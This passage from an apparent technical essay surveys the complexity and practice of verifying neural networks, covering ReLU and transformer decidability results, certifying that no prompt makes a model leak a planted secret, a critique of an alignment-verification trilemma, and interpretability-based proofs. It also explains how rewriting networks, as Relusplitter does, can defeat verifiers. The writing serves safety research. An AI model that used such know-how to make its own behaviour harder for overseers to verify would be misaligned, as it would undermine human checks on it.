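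Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs that proof. To show that the problem is in NP, we need a short certificate that a forbidden output is possible. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLUs receive a positive number, because the input itself consists of real numbers, which might take very many digits to write down. Once we fix that list, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time. The hard part is finding the right list, since 300 ReLUs allow about 2 × 10^90 of them.

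To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, we can turn a 3-SAT problem into a network with one hidden layer:

1. For each true-or-false variable, create an input x between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
2. Compute ½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½) for each variable. This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive if x is anything in between.
3. For each condition, such as "a or b or not c", compute ReLU(c − a − b). For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.
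4. Add up the results of step 2 as one output and the results of step 3 as another.

Both outputs can be 0 at once exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition. Step 2 matters because the inputs are real numbers. Sälzer and Lange had to fix the corresponding step in the 2017 proof, among others. Therefore, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the verification problem for all ReLU networks only if P = NP.

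### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* proves that every nontrivial semantic property of such networks is undecidable if they can store numbers of any size and run without limit. The networks in that model can also use the instructions of a simple register machine, which are to add 1 to a number, subtract 1 or jump to another instruction. Those instructions alone can compute anything a Turing machine can, so the proof does not depend on anything specific to neural networks.

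The result no longer holds with fixed precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network whose state is D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. An algorithm can compute which states a finite automaton can reach, but a network with a state of 1,000 16-bit numbers has about 10^4,816 states.

Most language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer's attention heads score other positions and take a weighted average of the information stored there. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, while hardmax attention gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Hardmax is easier to analyse, so many theorems assume it.

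In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, transformers that classify text rather than generate it. They ask whether any text makes a given encoder output 1. The problem is undecidable for hardmax encoders that take texts of any length, even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the length. In the proof, the encoder checks whether the text spells out a solution to a tiling puzzle, so deciding whether any text makes it output 1 means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

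The problem becomes decidable if we limit the length of the text or fix the numerical precision, but it remains hard. With fixed precision and no limit on length, it is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a different kind of attention, in which each head selects a single position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete. In the hardest cases, the length of the shortest text that a transformer accepts can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer, like 2^(2^N), which has 309 digits for N = 10. These cases cannot arise in a model with a context window of a million tokens.

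Rice's theorem applies to a transformer that can write out an unlimited chain of reasoning. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can then compute anything a Turing machine can. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the construction in that proof needs bits in proportion to the Turing machine's running time and is exponentially slower than the machine. A deployed model, however, has a fixed number of bits and a limited context window.

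| Network | Assumptions | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward ReLU | Exact arithmetic, fixed number of inputs | Can an allowed input give a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
| Recurrent | Unlimited numbers and steps | Any nontrivial semantic property | Undecidable |
| Hardmax encoder | Any length, precision grows with the logarithm of length | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
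| Hardmax encoder | Limited length, with the limit written in unary | Does it accept any text? | NP-complete |
| Encoder | Any length, fixed precision | Does it accept any text? | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer whose heads each select one position | Any length, fixed precision | Does it accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax transformer with chain of thought | Unlimited steps and precision | Any nontrivial semantic property | Undecidable |

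### Certifying that no prompt leaks a secret

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of a deployed model. It limits the length of prompts and answers, uses finite arithmetic and assumes a judge that determines whether an answer reveals the secret. If someone supplies a prompt that makes the model reveal the secret, we can check it by running the model. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete, so unless NP = co-NP, some safe models have no short certificate of their safety.

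Some kinds of transformer are easier to certify than others. Suppose a model has a single attention head that looks at the whole prompt, and that it leaks when β + A/B is positive. Here β is a constant, A and B are each sums of one contribution per token, and B is always positive. Multiplying by B gives βB + A, which has the same sign and is also a sum of one contribution per token. We can therefore find the prompt with the largest sum by choosing the token with the largest contribution at each position separately, and the model can leak only if that sum is positive. A similar method works if earlier layers look only at short stretches of neighbouring tokens.

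With two heads, the expression becomes β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂. Multiplying out no longer gives a separate contribution for each token, so we cannot choose the tokens one at a time. Exact certification is already co-NP-complete for this model, and also for a model with two layers that look at the whole prompt, even if each layer has only one head. Real language models have many such layers, so the easy case does not cover them.

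Feng and Stiller also planted secrets in language models and recorded the answers to all 4,096 prompts in a set designed for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. Testing 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases.

### The alignment verification trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), Ayushi Agarwal argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can have all three of the following properties:

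- It is sound, meaning that it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete, meaning that it certifies every aligned system.
- It is tractable, meaning that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

The argument rests on two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable, because verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for Turing-complete ones. The second is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. Such a procedure has time for only finitely many queries, and some misaligned system gives the same answers to those queries as an aligned one, so the procedure must reject both to remain sound.

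Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, which leaves only the NP-hardness part of the first theorem. That part is too broad as stated, because it covers every nontrivial alignment property. For example, "outputs at most 0.5 when every input is zero" is nontrivial, but we can check it by running the network once. The general problem, with arbitrary networks and arbitrary linear requirements, is NP-hard, but, as with the containment argument, a developer needs to verify only one system.

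A more serious problem with the second theorem is that its proof assumes the procedure learns about the system only through queries, although Agarwal's definition gives it the whole system. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier outputs 1 if its input x is greater than a stored number θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester could easily miss the difference. But anyone who reads θ can tell with a single comparison whether the classifier is aligned. This procedure is sound, complete and tractable, so the theorem is false for examiners with white-box access.

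The proof also assumes that for any finite set of inputs, an aligned and a misaligned system can produce the same outputs on all of them. This assumption fails if the set contains every input the systems accept, as a finite set could for a deployed language model. This is a smaller problem, because no one could test all 10^4,699 inputs.

Agarwal also reports an attempt to verify that a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs outputs at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A fast verifier proved this for regions covering up to 49% of that square of inputs, but not for regions covering 64% or more. Agarwal attributes the failure to the second theorem, but this verifier calculates from the weights, covering infinitely many inputs in a single pass, and makes no queries. It failed on the larger regions either because its bounds were too loose or because the network's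 output falls below 0.5 somewhere in them. We could find out which, because 32 ReLUs divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each.

Unless P = NP, no procedure is sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks and all linear requirements, so part of the trilemma remains. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

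### Replacing a behaviour with a checkable condition

A sound but incomplete verifier checks a condition on the implementation that is sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour we want. A type checker, for example, works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts, so it can establish that adding two numbers gives a number without needing their values. Another example is a verifier that bans self-calls and requires every loop to fix its number of repetitions before it starts. Any program that passes will halt, provided its basic instructions do. The summing loop passes, but a program that keeps halving a number and rounding down until it reaches zero fails, even though it also always halts.

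Interval analysis applies the same idea to neural networks, using ranges of numbers instead of types. It starts with the range of each input, works out the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. Consider two networks that take a number x between −1 and 1. The first has only zero weights, and the second computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) using two separate neurons. Both always output 0. Suppose we want to prove that the output is at most 0.5.

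| | Zero weights | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the input | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Range of each hidden neuron | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Calculated range of the output | 0 to 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Proves that the output is at most 0.5? | Yes | No |

The analysis fails on the second network because it does not record that the two neurons always have the same value, so it has to allow for the first being 1 while the second is 0. The two networks compute the same function but only one passes the check, so passing is a syntactic trait. But every network that passes has the semantic trait of never outputting more than 0.5 on these inputs.

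A more careful analysis tracks some of the relationships between neurons' values. One common tool is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½. We can write the first neuron as x/2 + ¼ + e₁/4 and the second as x/2 + ¼ + e₂/4, where e₁ and e₂ are unknowns between −1 and 1. When we subtract, the x/2 terms cancel and leave (e₁ − e₂)/4, which is at most 0.5. This bound is just enough to prove the requirement, but not to prove that the output is at most 0.4.

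We can do better by splitting the inputs at zero. Both neurons are 0 when x is negative and equal x when x is positive, so their difference is exactly 0 in either case. Many verifiers combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. Given enough time, it can determine whether any ReLU network has the property being checked, assuming exact arithmetic. The false alarms therefore come from stopping early, whereas no amount of time can remove them from checkers for arbitrary programs.

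Rewriting a network can make it harder to verify without changing what it computes. For example, if z is always positive, then ReLU(z) equals z, and so does ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1. The first version never switches between on and off, so a verifier can treat it as linear. Both ReLUs in the second version switch when z passes 1, which may force the verifier to split the inputs. A tool called Relusplitter automates this general kind of rewriting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 120 problems that include original networks and versions rewritten by Relusplitter. Two verifiers solved all 120, but another solved only 27.5%.

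Developers can also make verification easier by training a network to pass the check. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. One classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255. When the developers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks that are easier to check may therefore be worse at their task, whereas adding an output filter to a harmless program does not make it worse at its task.

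### Limits on how fast the output can change

Another sufficient condition uses the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. If a network has constant 1 and outputs 0.1 at some input, it outputs at most 0.5 at every input within a distance of 0.4.

We can calculate an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights. Each layer's weights stretch distances by at most some factor, and ReLU never stretches them, so multiplying the factors together gives a bound for the whole network. Some architectures rescale the weights so that each factor is at most 1, which guarantees a constant of at most 1 regardless of how the network is trained.

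This check is also syntactic, because two networks that compute the same function can get different bounds. The network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has two layers with a factor of √2 each, so its bound is 2, although its output is always 0 and its true Lipschitz constant is 0. The network with zero weights computes the same function and gets a bound of 0.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such limits suit transformers badly. They become looser with every layer, and they prevent attention from switching sharply from one position to another, which many algorithms require. They also apply to distances between the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, not to distances between texts. Removing the word "not" from an instruction changes the text only slightly but should often change the answer a lot.

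### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In a typical problem, the verifier is given a network, an image and a limit on how much each pixel can change, and it must either prove that the classification stays the same or find a counterexample. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck, a verifier written with the help of AI, came a close second. The table shows some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report.

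| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% |
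| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but it had only 18 verification problems, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers were hard to verify although they had only two or three layers.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark's organisers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten answers on other benchmarks that the competition counted as wrong. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but the competition does not yet require verifiers to supply checkable proofs when they answer "safe". Ladner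 and colleagues call such a requirement a long-term goal.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, and the rounding depends on the software, the hardware and the order of the operations. The same weights can therefore give different answers on different machines for inputs close to a decision boundary. Feng and Stiller found a similar effect in language models, where in one of 48 cases, running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed whether any of them revealed the secret. The weights alone do not determine which function a system computes, so a guarantee also has to specify how the system runs them.

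Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than any network in the table. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It estimates how far the outputs can move when the numbers representing the input tokens change slightly, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, tests showed that some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests detected no errors in 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of cases certified fell from 54% to 40% at one size of change. A safety factor chosen by testing does not prove that the certificates are correct. The method also covers only small changes to the numbers, and replacing one token with another may be a much larger change.

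### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

General-purpose verifiers treat all networks much the same way. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues instead use an explanation of how a particular network works to shorten a proof of its performance. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a proof by enumeration has to run the network on about 16.8 million inputs.

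If the attention head puts most of its weight on the largest number, and the rest of the network copies whatever the head attends to, we can prove a bound on the network's accuracy in two parts. The first part compares the attention scores for pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096. The second checks that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly, with enough margin to tolerate the small weight the head puts on the others.

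Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that the explanation did not account for. A short proof has to assume the worst about each piece of noise, and these worst cases add up even if they would never occur together.

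Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks trained to combine elements of a finite group, an algebraic structure that generalises addition on a clock face. They used it to compare explanations of how these networks work, and found that earlier explanations were not enough to prove any useful bound on the networks' accuracy.

In these proofs, the mechanism is only evidence of the network's accuracy, which depends only on its outputs. But the length of the proof depends on the mechanism. The short proof for a network that attends to the largest number would not work for one that stored the answer to every list separately, even if both had the same outputs.

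## How far a network's behaviour fixes its internal computation

A small linear neural network, with no ReLUs, can add two numbers, x₁ and x₂, by holding x₁ in one hidden unit and x₂ in another, then summing them with readout weights of 1 and 1. If we change the hidden units to hold 2x₁ and x₂/2, and the readout weights to 1/2 and 2, the output is still x₁ + x₂ for every input.

The two networks differ in their sensitivity to noise in the hidden units. Suppose each hidden unit picks up an independent random error with variance s. The readout multiplies each variance by the square of its weight, so the errors add 2s to the variance of the output in the first network and (1/4 + 4)s = 4.25s in the second. Sensitivity to hidden noise is therefore a syntactic property, but on noisy hardware an examiner could measure this difference in the outputs.

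If W₁ is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of readout weights, the network computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ without changing the output, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. Q can rescale the hidden units, as above, or mix them together. All four networks in this table output x₁ + x₂.

| Hidden units | Readout weights | Variance added by hidden noise | Sum of squared weights |
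|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 1 | 2s | 4 |
| 2x₁ and x₂/2 | 1/2 and 2 | 4.25s | 8.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 1 and 0 | s | 5 |
| 0.84(x₁ + x₂) and 0 | 1.19 and 0 | 1.41s | 2.83 |

An invertible change turns any of the first three networks into either of the other two. The fourth is different because its hidden layer holds only the sum, so nobody could work out x₁ from it.

### Linear networks that fit the same data

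*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every two-layer linear network that fits a given dataset with the smallest possible sum of squared errors, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. It divides these networks into four classes.

| Class | Extra requirement | Hidden representations of the data |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest overall matrix W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
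| Minimum representation norm | Smallest hidden activations and readout weights | Fixed, up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest weights in both layers | Fixed, up to rotation and reflection |

The classes overlap, and all these networks fit the data equally well. The fourth adding network above belongs to the minimum-weight class. To show how little the first two classes constrain hidden representations, Braun and colleagues chose a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden representations of those items form the outline of an elephant.

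This freedom undermines representational similarity analysis, a common way of comparing networks with each other or with brains. The method measures how similar a system's internal responses are for each pair of inputs, then compares these similarities between systems. In the first adding network, the hidden responses to the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. In the rescaled network, which computes the same function, the responses are (2, 1/2) and (2, −1/2) and their cosine similarity is 0.88, so the two inputs appear much more alike.

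Braun and colleagues changed networks gradually while keeping their functions fixed. Similarity scores fluctuated unpredictably in the least-squares class but stayed constant for comparisons among the two minimum-norm classes, whose similarity patterns depend only on the training data. Another common method uses linear regression to measure how well one network's hidden layer predicts another's. Those scores depended more on the networks' classes than on whether they computed the same function. A linear decoder trained on one hidden layer soon failed as the weights drifted, although the network's outputs never changed.

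Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data also leave the hidden representation almost unconstrained. The effect of input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to weight noise does constrain the representation, because when that noise is suitably scaled, the expected error is smallest for exactly the minimum-representation class. Training often penalises large weights, which favours small-norm solutions, so trained networks may vary much less than this theory allows.

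A ReLU network's behaviour also leaves its internal computation partly open. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network gave every training image the same label as before, though this doesn't show that it computed the same function. We can preserve the function exactly by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or by adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, which is like adding an idle state to a Turing machine. In Braun and colleagues' tests, both changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

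### Clocks and pizzas

These examples show what is possible, but training might lead every network to the same method. Researchers have studied this using modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the number t sits at 30t degrees.

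- The clock algorithm adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two points.
- The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points and finds which line through the centre it lies on. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15 degrees and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is at 195 degrees. These are on the same line, and both pairs sum to 1. This requires only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute.

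The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Their clock network got every sum right with three circles.

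Changing how much the attention varied with the input changed which algorithm the network used. Constant attention produced the pizza algorithm and fully learned attention produced the clock algorithm. The transition between them was sharp, and wider networks took more input-dependent attention to reach it.

If only the final answer counts as output, "uses the pizza algorithm" is a syntactic trait, because the pizza and clock algorithms both give perfect accuracy. But each network also computes a score for every candidate answer. In the pizza algorithm, the score for the right answer falls as the two input numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, which doesn't happen in the clock algorithm. An examiner who sees the scores can therefore partly tell the two algorithms apart without reading the weights.

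Later work casts doubt on whether these networks used two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clocks and pizzas as two implementations of a single template based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and 13, so 10 is the only number in that range with remainders of 3 and 10. A network cannot split the problem exactly this way when the modulus is 59, because 59 is prime. Instead, each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on it, and several circles combined single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of different circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

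Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They grouped the first-layer neurons by circle and examined each group's activity over all pairs of inputs. The activity formed a flat disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do, in both supposed clocks and supposed pizzas, including trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

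Their evidence supports "nearly the same" better than "the same". Across hundreds of networks, their tests detected small differences between the two kinds of attention, and one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures showed a larger difference. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also had a component that depended on the sum of the inputs, as we would expect from the clock algorithm.

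Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a clearer difference in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks keep both angles separate in the first layer, so the activity there forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and needs four dimensions. The disc is a projection of this torus, so the researchers regard both as ways of carrying out a single underlying map from pairs of angles to their sum. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the training method in *Grokking Can Be Steered* and found that even networks that share an algorithm can spread it over different numbers of neurons.

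### Two networks that draw the same skull

The different networks for modular addition all seem reasonably well organised internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose internal organisation differs much more. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's output for every pixel. Each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

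One set of networks came from Picbreeder, where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues converted an evolved network that draws a skull into an ordinary layered network without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to teach another network to draw the same skull.

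The evolved network's hidden units showed recognisable parts and symmetries of the picture, while the trained network's units looked disorganised. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because the network handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. A unified, factored representation would be the ideal, handling each concept once and keeping independent concepts apart. For example, one unit could compute a left-right symmetric pattern that the network reuses for both sides of a face, while a fractured network would draw each side separately.

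The difference matters when someone changes the weights. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), small changes to the trained network tend to break the picture incoherently. Two networks can therefore behave alike but respond differently to damage or further training. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations may also make large models worse at generalising, being creative and continuing to learn. This is still a hypothesis because their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture.

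Later studies suggest that gradient descent may not be the only cause of fractured networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* finds that gradient descent can produce well-organised networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models instead of people choosing the pictures. The resulting network for the skull picture was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but none of its weights neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth or eyes.

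The two networks' outputs may also differ slightly. Kumar and colleagues describe the two pictures as identical, but the later study of depth and connectivity reports only that gradient descent can closely match the target. Even if every pixel matched, the networks' outputs could differ at coordinates between the pixels.

### When the function determines the weights

For many ReLU networks, the function the network computes almost completely determines its weights. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at some boundary, which puts a bend in the network's output, so the bends show where the units switch.

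Suppose we know that a network has one input, two hidden ReLUs and a constant added to its output. Its output is 0 up to x = 1, rises with slope 1 until x = 3, and then rises with slope 3. Each unit can produce only one bend, so one must switch at 1 and the other at 3. Both must be active to the right of their bends, because a unit active to the left would make the output slope downward below x = 1, where it is flat. The network therefore computes ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 3).

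Two kinds of change still leave the network's behaviour the same. We can list the units in either order, and we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number if we divide its outgoing weight by the same number. For example, 2ReLU(x − 3) equals ReLU(2x − 6).

In deeper networks, first-layer units switch on or off along straight boundaries, while the boundaries of later units bend where they cross those of earlier ones. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 that an examiner can often use these bends to recover the weights and the arrangement of the units from outputs alone. The method works only if the relevant boundaries cross within the inputs the examiner can test.

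Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved a related result the same year for networks whose layers never get wider from the input onwards. For each such architecture with at least two units in every hidden layer, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among almost all networks of that architecture. Not every network has this property. For instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) computes the same function as a network with only zero weights.

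Several conditions limit what these results establish about practical systems:

- The examiner usually has to know the architecture. With a third hidden unit, the network above could contain a duplicate or a unit with no effect on the output.
- The two functions must agree exactly over a whole region of inputs. A unit with an outgoing weight of a trillionth hardly changes the output, so approximate agreement tells us little about it.
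- The network must be made of ReLUs. A linear network has no bends, which is why the adding network had so much more freedom. The attention scores of a standard transformer also depend on a product of two weight matrices, so an invertible change to one can cancel out a change to the other.

A trait can therefore be syntactic among all programs and semantic within a narrower class. One example is the trait "has a hidden unit that switches at x = 1". It is syntactic among all programs, because a program with no hidden units could compute the same function from a stored list of slopes. But it is semantic among networks with one input and two hidden ReLUs whose output has two bends, because if two of these networks compute the same function, either both have the trait or both lack it.

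Sensitivity to hidden noise remains a syntactic property even there, because rescaling a unit changes the sensitivity without changing the function. More generally, if the function determines the weights only up to reordering and rescaling, it determines only the properties that reordering and rescaling leave unchanged.

An examiner who knows that a system belongs to such a class can thus learn about its internals with only black-box access. But the outputs cannot establish that the system belongs to the class, because programs outside the class compute the same functions.

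### When two systems compute in the same way

So far, "how a network computes" has sometimes meant its exact weights and sometimes its algorithm. Requiring two programs to have the same text is too strict for most purposes, because renaming a variable would count as changing the method. Requiring only that they compute the same function is too loose, because the summing loop and the formula would count as one method. It seems natural to look for a standard between these two and call it "the same algorithm".

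Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that no single equivalence relation captures when two programs express the same algorithm. People disagree about particular cases, and the right answer can depend on why they are asking. Small differences can also add up. Suppose a program sums the numbers from 1 to n in blocks of k, using a formula for each block's total. For n up to 1,000, setting k to 1 gives essentially a loop that adds one number at a time, and setting k to 1,000 gives the formula applied once to the whole range. Increasing k by one hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but if it never does, the loop and the formula are the same algorithm.

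One alternative is to choose a criterion that suits the purpose. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, start from the needs of someone repairing a system, such as a doctor treating a brain disorder. They consider a description faithful if it lets us find the smallest set of internal changes that would give the system a desired behaviour. A description of inputs and outputs alone cannot do this. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can find such changes for every system.

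Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion for comparing interpretations. They define an interpretation as a simpler causal model that reproduces a network's behaviour and correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's internal states. An interpretation's implementations are all the networks it describes in this way. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

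This definition requires us to fix a level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise any two networks that compute the same function share an interpretation, the trivial model that goes from input to output in one step. We also have to limit which correspondences between the two networks' internal states we allow. If any one-to-one correspondence is allowed, however complicated, a single unused variable in one network can encode the entire internal state of the other.

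They also offer a test that doesn't require anyone to interpret the networks. To compare networks A and B:

1. Alter parts of A that don't matter for the behaviour, which gives a variant with the same interpretation.
2. Check whether A's hidden representations are closer to the variant's or to B's. Two representations are close if each is nearly a linear function of the other.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat with other variants.

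If A and B share an interpretation, each network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Scores were high between transformers that used the same procedure, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

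Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had concluded that the two families use different circuits to complete these sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. However, two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

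The agreement with known procedures is encouraging, but the result depends on which parts the tester alters and on using linear similarity as the measure. Linear similarity is unaffected by any invertible change of the hidden layer, so the original and rescaled adding networks count as identical even though one is more than twice as sensitive to hidden noise. The measure therefore suits someone asking which quantities a network represents, but not an engineer choosing a network for noisy hardware.

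The choice of criterion also affects the modular-addition dispute. The table compares a network whose first-layer activity forms a disc with one whose activity forms a torus, alongside the first two adding networks.

| What has to match | Original and rescaled adding networks | Disc and torus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different | Different |
| Hidden layer, up to an invertible linear change | Same | Different |
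| Abstract algorithm | Same | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Final answers | Same | Same, if both have learned the task perfectly |

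## Intelligence, understanding and consciousness as properties of the process

Two networks that add numbers by different methods are equally good at adding. Some philosophers think that intelligence, understanding and consciousness, by contrast, depend on the process, so a system could behave exactly as a being with one of these traits would and still lack it. If they are right, behavioral tests alone could not settle whether a system has the trait.

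### A machine that looks up every reply

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might type is not enough for intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. His counterexample works as follows:

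1. Before the test, a team of programmers lists every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
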